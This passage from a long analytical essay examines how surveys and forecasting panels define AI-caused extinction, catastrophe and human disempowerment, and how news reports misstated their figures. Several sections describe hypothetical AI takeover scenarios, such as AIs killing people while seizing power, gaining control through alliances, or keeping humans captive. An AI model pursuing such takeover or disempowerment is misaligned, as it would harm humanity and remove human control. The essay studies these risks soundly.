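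Only humans answer the question, so the measure excludes artificial minds, which means outcome 5 could fall in the survey's best category.

### Should a takeover without collapse count?

In the online discussion of the results, a commenter objected that the main definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe from AI takeover that the commenter expected. A typical takeover, on this view, would produce a rapidly growing economy and leave some humans alive, so neither output nor population would stay below FRI's thresholds. The commenter gave several examples:

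- AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, which is still enough to support an enormous population.
- AIs gain control of a powerful country through alliances and diplomacy, and never have a reason to kill large numbers of people.
- AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully, and end up owning almost everything.
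- AIs keep humans alive for purposes of their own, such as gloating, and force them to do things they never agreed to.

Only the last of these resembles outcome 3. The others are mostly about humanity losing its future, and the commenter accepted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful ones would be. So the objection is mainly about lost control, although the commenter added that permanent totalitarian rule by humans probably wouldn't cause an economic collapse either.

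FRI replied that it had wanted a definition close to Toby Ord's broader one. It interviewed experts but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred or whether humanity's potential had been destroyed. Its advisers from the concerned group thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and FRI took that group's high forecasts as a sign that these two outcomes did.

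The group's other answers give the commenter some support. FRI asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. A typical concerned participant thought displacement more likely than not by mid-century, but put the probability of extinction or collapse by 2100 at 20%. That leaves a large probability for futures in which AI is in charge and humanity hasn't collapsed. These futures need not be bad. The question also covers people choosing to rely on AI advisers, and some participants said they didn't see displacement as necessarily negative. FRI says that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

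FRI's difficulty with dystopia is a less convincing reason to leave it out. No judge could wait a million years to see whether a collapse was permanent, so the definition FRI chose can't practically be settled either. That definition does use quantities someone could in principle measure, but the long-term survey did the same for well-being. A third condition could have required the median country's life evaluation to stay below 1 for a million years. It would have had all the weaknesses of the ladder, but participants would have known that lasting misery counted. Lost potential is a harder case because a judge would also need to know what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

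The commenter proposed defining takeover by whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. FRI thought this was a promising direction. Such a test would include outcomes 2 and 3, whatever the AIs did with their power, but would generally exclude outcome 4, where humans are still in control.

### Conditional trees and the return to extinction

FRI's next large study of AI risk, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), used extinction as its only outcome. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, asking each for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and for events that would substantially change it. As in the XPT, extinction meant a population below 5,000. The project began in May 2022, before the adversarial collaboration, so the choice of extinction doesn't show that FRI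 had tried broader definitions and rejected them.

The team turned the experts' suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view. FRI ranked the questions by value of information. If U is extinction and C is the event in a question, this is

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

where D measures how far the new probability is from the old one, and is zero when they are equal. An event scores highly if it would change the forecast a great deal and has a reasonable chance of happening. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

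The scores depend on the choice of U. If an event would raise the chance of permanent AI-backed tyranny from 5% to 50% but leave the chance of extinction at 1%, its value of information in this study would be zero.

One of the highest-scoring questions concerns oppression. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will harm a country's people in any of several ways, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. In the comparison with platform questions, the superforecasters found only one question more informative, which was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the response being ineffective. McCaslin and colleagues classed the loss of voting rights and free movement as a warning sign, and scored it by how much it would change the forecast that fewer than 5,000 people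 would remain.

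## 2024 to 2026: what respondents meant and how the figures were reported

AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, and headlines soon reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The 5% was the median answer to a broader question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Most reporters left out disempowerment, as AI Impacts had already done in some of its own headings.

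### How "disempowerment" dropped out

Grace and colleagues printed the full questions in their preprint, but in the abstract they used the phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction". This wording replaces the questions' description of what happens to humans with a judgement of how bad it is, so the category can exclude comfortable captivity under AI and include a permanent human dictatorship.

Later parts of the preprint use shorter wording. The section on the extinction-or-disempowerment question is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and a table caption describes the answers as estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction". Grace and colleagues kept the heading in the journal version of October 2025, and AI Impacts listed the three variants under "Human extinction" on its results page. The exact wording appears nearby each time, but someone skimming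 for a figure could easily miss it. AI Impacts was more careful in the blog post announcing the survey, which gives the median as 5% or more for "human extinction or similar".

The news reports went further. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) refers to an "extinction-level event". It also repeats a remark that Grace, the survey's leader, had made to New Scientist, that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity". Her quoted remark doesn't mention disempowerment.

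Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* describes a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This mixes up two variants of the question. Only one mentions an inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. IT Brew reported an "average estimate of 5%" for "future AI advances causing human extinction", which repeats the question's wording but omits its second half. Readers usually take "average" to mean the mean, which was 16.2%.

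The Independent's headline, *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, has the same omission, but the article adds "or other extremely bad outcomes". The article attributes this view to 48% of participants, but that was the share among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents, it was 58%.

The next table shows how each wording changes which futures a reader would think the 5% covers.

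| Wording | Source | Tolerable life under AI | Lasting misery under AI | Lasting misery under a human regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Survey question | Depends on "severe" | Included if permanent | Doubtful |
| "outcomes as bad as human extinction" | Abstract by Grace and colleagues | Only if judged as bad as extinction | Included if judged that bad | Included if judged that bad |
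| "human extinction or similar" | Blog post by AI Impacts | Unclear | Probably included | Unclear |
| "extinction, or other extremely bad outcomes" | The Independent | Depends on the reader | Included | Included |
| "extinction-level event" | Washington Examiner | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| "wipe out humanity" | Gizmodo | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| "human extinction" | IT Brew | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

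The question clearly covered only one future worse than extinction, which was lasting misery under AI. Readers of the last three versions would have no reason to think that respondents had been asked about it.

IFLScience kept the longer phrase, "human extinction or severe disempowerment", by quoting a passage from the preprint. The passage itself has a mistake. It reports that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but the median was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half had answered above 10%. The correct description is "10% or more".

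### Objections to asking for a probability

Some researchers objected to the survey itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already expect doom, and objected that respondents had to assume in some of them that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, or what the AI could do and when.

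Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the long-run impact question, but it can't explain the answers on extinction or disempowerment, which had a higher mean and came from questions that didn't assume HLMI. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because when a question leaves out how the disaster happens and what life is like afterwards, two people can both answer 5% with very different futures in mind. Specifying a mechanism wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates, since the loss-of-control variant includes one and received the highest answers.

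Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Grace replied that surveys should cover other concerns too, but that at least one should find out whether researchers take existential risk seriously.

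O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, more broadly reject asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for them to describe the risks in their own terms. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take their own survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each.

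Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The categories closest to the five test outcomes were much smaller:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
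| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | People using AI to influence or control others |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing agency or meaning through automation |

None of the 51 categories is for suffering. An answer about permanent AI-backed tyranny could have gone under power concentration, manipulation or existential risk. An answer about tormented artificial minds would probably have gone under advanced AI, the only category described as including sentient systems, but the one example that O'Donovan and colleagues give there is a remark that artificial general intelligence is "the most interesting one". Their existential risk category also merges different outcomes, and its example, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", includes both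 a takeover and extinction. An open question lets people say what they mean, but researchers lose the distinctions if they sort the answers into broad categories.

The 3.4% is a share of people and the ESPAI's median of 5% is a probability, so the two figures are compatible. If every researcher saw a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of damaging misinformation, all of them might name misinformation as their main worry. The ESPAI's ratings of eleven scenarios show a similar order of concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how much extreme concern they attracted, misinformation came first and authoritarian control third. The scenario in which AI with the wrong goals becomes powerful and reduces the human role in decisions came tenth.

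The ESPAI's answers varied enormously, so the objection that probabilities hide disagreement is also exaggerated. Its stronger point is that readers can't tell from a percentage which future the respondent had in mind.

O'Donovan's survey was larger than the ESPAI, but a smaller share of the people invited completed it. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, and 5.3% finished. In the 2023 ESPAI, 14% of the people contacted reached the last question. The ESPAI also paid its respondents, which may have attracted people with less interest in the subject.

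### What is known about the written comments

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replied to various criticisms at about the time the journal article came out in October 2025, and defended the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. Grace tested whether the finding would hold up given that some people dropped out or skipped questions. If the 5% of respondents who didn't finish were the least worried, and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the extinction-or-disempowerment question were the next least worried, the true medians for the two question types would be at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%.

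The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure does not depend on people with a special interest in AI risk either. The median was 9% among those who had thought about these impacts a lot or a great deal.

These checks are good evidence that the 5% isn't a result of who answered, at least among people who started the survey. They can't show which outcomes respondents had in mind, and Grace lists this uncertainty among the survey's most serious limitations. According to the FAQ, nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes, and the share for extinction may be low.

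Grace offers two reasons for thinking so. The first is an impression that AI researchers often express more concern about other issues than about extinction. This is weak evidence, because someone who worries most about misinformation could still mean literal extinction when they answer 5%. The second, more direct reason is that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in written comments, which AI Impacts invites from a random subset of respondents after certain questions. According to a footnote, "a number of respondents" described outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category.

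Grace doesn't quote these comments in the FAQ or say how many there were, and in the journal article Grace and colleagues categorise only the written answers about which occupation machines will automate last. Readers therefore can't tell from either text whether any respondent mentioned lasting suffering, permanent tyranny or another fate worse than extinction. "Similarly bad or disempowering" could equally describe a comment about torture or one about humans living as pampered pets. The article also doesn't list what respondents added under the "other" option in the ratings of eleven scenarios. Only 115 people used that option, and 75% of them considered their own addition a substantial or extreme concern. Even a simple count of how many comments mentioned death, lost control, oppression or suffering would help, although people who write comments may not be typical. AI Impacts has released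 the anonymised responses to the 2023 survey, so outside analysts could make such a count if the file includes the comments.

The FAQ also affects how to read an earlier claim. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues still suggest, based on the similar medians, that most "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction or disempowerment. They now contrast these with "other bad outcomes" in general, not only with less severe ones, but the medians can't support this broader claim any better than the original one. If the claim is right and literal extinction is only a small share of the answers, most of the probability was for disempowerment, which the headlines left out.

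### When the combined category misleads

Grace points out that many purposes don't require distinguishing extinction from similarly bad outcomes. For example, the survey disproves the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, whichever disaster respondents had in mind. The combined figure is also good enough to justify more research, or a precaution that makes every outcome in the category less likely, such as delaying a powerful system until its developers understand it.

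Whether the whole category can be treated as extinction when judging the stakes depends on its worst outcomes. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A 5% chance of extinction then reduces expected value by 5 points, and a 5% chance of permanent subsistence, worth 5, reduces it by almost as much, 4.75 points. But a 5% chance of a miserable future worth −40 reduces it by 7 points, and if that future is worth −1,000, by 55. Treating the whole category as extinction could therefore severely underestimate the stakes if the category includes outcomes much worse than extinction.

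Comparisons between causes are even less reliable. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100. Compared with that figure, the ESPAI's 5% makes AI look about 68 times as dangerous. If only a fifth of the 5% were for literal extinction, the ratio would fall to about 14, and it still wouldn't account for the different respondents and time limits.

Individual estimates have the same problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates of "p(doom)", a popular name for the probability of disaster from AI. Elon Musk's is about 20%, Geoffrey Hinton's is 10–20%, and Dario Amodei's is 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Axios warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The estimates may therefore not be comparable.

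Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* starts from surveys in which AI researchers consider extinction plausible, then argues that killing everyone would be difficult. Like the XPT teams' argument about remote villagers, this argument has little bearing on the part of the ESPAI's 5% that was for disempowerment.

The choice of safeguards also depends on how an answer is split between extinction and disempowerment. Suppose respondents G and H both answer 5%, but G assigns 4 points to extinction and 1 to disempowerment, while H does the reverse. A network of shelters that halved the chance of extinction and left the survivors free would reduce G's total to 3% but H's only to 4.5%. If the survivors instead came under the AI's permanent control, both totals would stay at 5%, because the shelters would have turned some cases of extinction into cases of disempowerment. If the AI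 then treated those people cruelly, the shelters would have made an outcome worse than extinction more likely, while the totals would still be 5%.

A respondent who answered 5% could put the risk of lasting human misery under AI anywhere from 0% to 5%. The respondent may also expect misery under a human dictatorship or among artificial minds, which the question mostly doesn't count, so their estimate of the total risk of lasting suffering could be higher than 5%. The headline version, "5% chance of human extinction", is more misleading because it suggests that the researchers considered only whether people would survive.

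## 2025 and 2026: outcome definitions in newer surveys and panels

The results of the 2024 ESPAI were still unpublished in October 2025. Grace and colleagues' article from that month covers surveys only up to 2023, and researchers who wanted a benchmark for expert opinion were still using the 2023 figures in March 2026. Other organisations asked experts their own questions about disaster. Some defined it by the number of deaths, as the XPT had, or reused the ESPAI's phrase about disempowerment, and others wrote new definitions.

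### A monthly panel keeps the 10% threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and members of the public also take part. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks and also included superforecasters. Participants made forecasts about an AI-related catastrophe, which FRI defined by taking everyone living when a five-year period begins and asking whether more than 10% of them have died when it ends (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The 10% threshold and the five-year period come from the XPT.

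The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' forecasts without a scenario, from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the XPT's figures for comparison. All figures are medians.

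| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

FRI describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous as the slow one, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The rapid scenario is also LEAP's closest match to the ESPAI's assumption that HLMI exists. The 10% is therefore a better starting point than the 5% for comparing the panel with the ESPAI's long-run impact question, although the ESPAI category has no minimum number of deaths.

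When no scenario is specified, the LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is less than half that of the XPT's AI experts. Both questions require the same share of humanity to die, so that threshold can't explain the difference, but the rule about which causes count might. FRI describes the LEAP event as one that AI "directly" causes, whereas XPT participants also considered pathogens and wars that AI helped to bring about. The samples also differ, because the XPT had about 30 AI specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP also draws on economists and technologists.

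Another small change makes the threshold easier to reach. The XPT required AI to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, whereas the LEAP definition, read literally, counts everyone who dies during the five years, including people who would have died anyway. Nearly 4% of humanity dies in an ordinary five-year period, so AI would need to kill only about another 6%. Even on this reading, camps that killed 1% of humanity every year would bring the five-year total to about 9%, still below the threshold.

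In the same panel, experts' estimates depended heavily on the threshold for harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 2% chance of the death of more than a tenth of humanity by the same year. For the first outcome, superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts, survey and deadline were the same for both outcomes, so the definition accounts for the whole thirtyfold difference, and a journalist could report either figure as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster.

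Neither figure depends on how survivors live. FRI asked a separate question about political oppression, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. This is relevant to outcome 4 (lasting misery under a human regime that AI keeps in power) because such a regime could begin with a country becoming authoritarian. But a country can become authoritarian without AI keeping its rulers in power, and an election can later reverse the change.

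None of the Wave 9 results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights concerns extinction, disempowerment or suffering. It says other recent waves covered robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, AI research and development, and timelines.

### Language models forecast disempowerment

In September 2026 FRI did add disempowerment to its list of outcomes, but it put the question to machines. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook is a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI language models, with the median of the four as the main figure. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these outcomes:

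- a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 10% of the world's population
- a catastrophe of that size with AI as the proximate cause
- "AI-enabled human disempowerment"
- cumulative harm from AI incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI

Illness and economic damage can count in place of deaths when defining the incidents. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a death at $2.2 million. Counting illness includes survivors' suffering only when it shows up as ill health. The two catastrophe forecasts count only deaths.

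The models' forecasts for the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These are higher than the LEAP experts' forecasts, and the 2100 figure is very close to the 12% from the XPT's AI experts. The models' training data may include text about the tournament, so the similarity isn't independent support for the 12%. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

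FRI introduces the dashboard by contrasting the LEAP figures with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. FRI describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, but Axios had listed Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". If Amodei meant extinction, he disagrees with the panel even more than it appears, because the panel's 2% by 2050 also covers other outcomes. If he meant a broader category that includes survivors under AI control, he and the panel may disagree much less about how many people will die.

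### One million deaths, $100 billion or authoritarian lock-in

A much looser definition produced some of the highest figures of the period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT led the study, which had 272 experts and ran for three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the next five years.

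Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of several areas. These levels included more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Their average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. They still put five risks above 10% under what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations.

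Differences in definition explain most of the large gap between these figures and the 0.3% that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's million, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost more than $100 billion.

LEAP's question about smaller events allows a rough check, because it shares the $100 billion figure. Experts who supposed that such an event would happen by 2050 gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that implies

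0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

for an event by 2031, well within the range of the Delphi results. The match is partly luck. LEAP also counts events that kill only 50 people, the Delphi averages are means, and each of them covers a single risk, so the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 would be higher. But two panels that seem to differ by a factor of 70 come out fairly close once the thresholds are similar, which suggests that their members don't see the next five years so very differently.

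The Delphi definition is unusual in including something close to outcome 4. A permanent dictatorship qualifies as catastrophic even if it kills nobody, and outcome 3 (lasting misery under AI) would qualify too, since democracy could hardly survive it. The scale puts such a regime at the same level as a large financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. For centralisation of power, one of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was 18.0%. An expert could have reached the top level by thinking of economic losses, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance of permanent tyranny.

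The five-year limit also affects which cases of lasting misery count. A regime that takes power in 2029 could count as catastrophic under this definition, but one that takes power in 2035 falls outside the period. Nobody could confirm in 2030 that a year-old dictatorship would last.

Publicity for the study was more careful than the headlines about the ESPAI had been, and made clear that "catastrophic" didn't mean extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) explained the 10% as a chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

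### New uses of "extinction or disempowerment"

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

The wording resembles the ESPAI's, but it differs in two ways that should raise respondents' estimates. It doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague also counts. It also drops the requirement that disempowerment be "similarly" severe to extinction. On a plain reading, Outcome 2 (tolerable life under AI) therefore counts if it is permanent, however pleasant life is.

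The 2100 deadline would tend to lower the estimates, though in the ESPAI a limit of 100 years made little difference to the mean. The most obvious reason for the high median is that the participants had built careers around existential risk. Even the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of only 9%. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, so the results mostly repeated familiar views.

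Attendees' comments show that they interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One excluded futures in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if present-day humans are gone. Another counted only a loss of control in which few or no human values survive, and excluded the deliberate creation of a successor species. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad", so much of this person's answer covered an outcome that might not be bad.

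In the online discussion, an AI safety researcher gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover has about a 25% chance of ending in extinction over the following three centuries. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of takeover followed by extinction and about a 26% chance of takeover with survivors. The estimates do not cover how those survivors would live.

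As in the ESPAI, it is unclear whether outcome 4 counts. The same attendees did care about this danger, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing takeovers by humans using AI, with a permanent authoritarian state given as the example. Anyone using the 25% to gauge their worry about such a state would have to guess whether they had included it.

### An audience at Harvard

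In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 the ESPAI's question. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range and the mean was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

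Kestin and Soares copied the ESPAI's words about extinction and disempowerment exactly, so the gap isn't due to the definition of the outcome. But they also told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone sees a 30% risk if companies are left alone and a 10% risk if governments step in, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. That person would answer 20% to the ESPAI question and 30% to the Harvard one.

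The format also changed, with respondents choosing from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Only two ranges were below 20%, and the middle one, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which made it an easy choice for anyone unsure. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's list had instead leaned towards low answers. Kestin and Soares counted everyone in the lowest range as 2.5% when calculating the mean, which could have raised it by at most 2.5 points.

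Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who attended the talk. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact sentence from a 2023 public statement that earlier polls had also used. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement varied by more than 50 points across groups given the same wording. Some of that variation may reflect changes over time, but time can't explain all of it, because the undergraduates answered after the voters and were much less worried.

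The same people answered an identically worded question before and after the talk. After about an hour of argument and discussion, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median moved into the 60–80% range, though most people didn't change their answer. The average rose by 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts because two of them chose a lower range. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed to the overall increase, since respondents had just heard a speaker argue for a high figure.

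Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about "the end of humanity". The newspaper defined this as advanced AI causing, before 2050, either extinction or a "comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future". The most pessimistic respondents, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, put the probability at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

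"Loss of human control" excludes outcome 4 more clearly than "disempowerment of the human species" does, because a human dictator who commands the AI still has control. It also lets respondents include outcome 2 more easily, since people can lose all control over the future and still live comfortably. The label "the end of humanity" makes outcome 2 harder to include because it suggests extinction.

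### Tracing a November 2026 headline

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The survey is almost certainly a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article on that poll, gives 39.2% for slowing down and 15.7% for a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%.

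One question was about AI's long-term effect on humanity. According to Playtech, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The question is similar to the ESPAI's on long-run impact, but without the example of extinction in brackets. Outcomes 1, 3 and 4 would each be an extremely negative effect on humanity, so that category includes futures worse than extinction.

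The ESPAI's 9% for the worst outcome in 2023 is an average probability, whereas the Cybernews figure of 9.7% is the share of people who picked the worst answer, about ten of the 103. The two figures are nearly equal by coincidence, and the Cybernews figure leaves out any probability that the other respondents gave to an extremely negative effect.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the poll's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the 2023 ESPAI, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the variant. The two results are hard to compare because "catastrophe" can mean anything from a major cyberattack to human extinction. Another headline result was that nearly two-thirds found a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible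 within five years. That isn't a probability of any outcome, since a person can find a risk plausible and still think the disaster very unlikely.

### The five test outcomes under the new definitions

The next table applies the definitions to the five test outcomes. Each answer assumes that the outcome happens within the survey's time limit. FRI's dashboard uses nearly the same catastrophe threshold as LEAP, so the two share a row.

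| Definition | 1. Everyone dies | 2. Tolerable life under AI | 3. Lasting misery under AI | 4. Lasting misery under a human regime | 5. Suffering of artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP and dashboard: a tenth of humanity dies | Yes | Only with mass death | Only with mass death | Only with mass death | Only with mass human death |
| Delphi study: top level of harm | Yes | Probably, if democracy ends | Yes | Yes | No clear rule |
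| Summit: extinction or permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes, if permanent | Yes, if permanent | Doubtful | Only if humans also die out or lose power |
| Harvard: the ESPAI's wording | Yes | Depends on "severe" | Yes, if permanent | Doubtful | Only if humans also die out or lose power |
| Svenska Dagbladet: extinction or loss of control | Yes | Probably, if permanent | Yes, if permanent | Probably not | Only if humans also die out or lose control |
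| Cybernews: "extremely negative" effect | Yes | Respondent decides | Yes | Yes | Respondent decides |

Only the definitions in the Delphi study and the Cybernews poll clearly include both kinds of human misery, but they also include much milder events or let respondents decide what counts. A high estimate from either could therefore reflect a large probability of lasting misery or none at all.

### Asking about the welfare of artificial minds

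Outcome 5 (vast numbers of sentient artificial minds suffering) does not clearly fit any row of the table. The Delphi study came closest to covering it, because harm to the welfare of AI systems was among the risks it measured. But none of the ten areas of harm on its scale treated an AI system as a possible victim, and it is hard to see what a million deaths would mean for software that its owners can copy, pause and restore. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many experts found this difficult, and several explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, not a view of how serious the risk was. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main chart for this reason.

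*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey from early 2025, was entirely about "digital minds", which Caviola and Saad define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, 20% that one will exist by 2030 and 65% that one will exist by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented among the respondents.

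The questionnaire in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) describes a world in which digital minds "collectively possess significant welfare capacity". Welfare capacity is the ability to fare well or badly, so the phrase applies equally to a billion contented minds and a billion tormented ones. A forecast that such a world will arrive indicates how much is at stake for artificial minds, but not whether they will suffer.

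Caviola and Saad also asked experts directly whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative on balance. The experts reached no consensus but leaned slightly towards positive. This question comes nearest to asking about outcome 5 of any in the surveys since 2012 that this history covers. The result is far from reassuring, since a slight lean towards positive is consistent with a substantial chance that the balance is negative.

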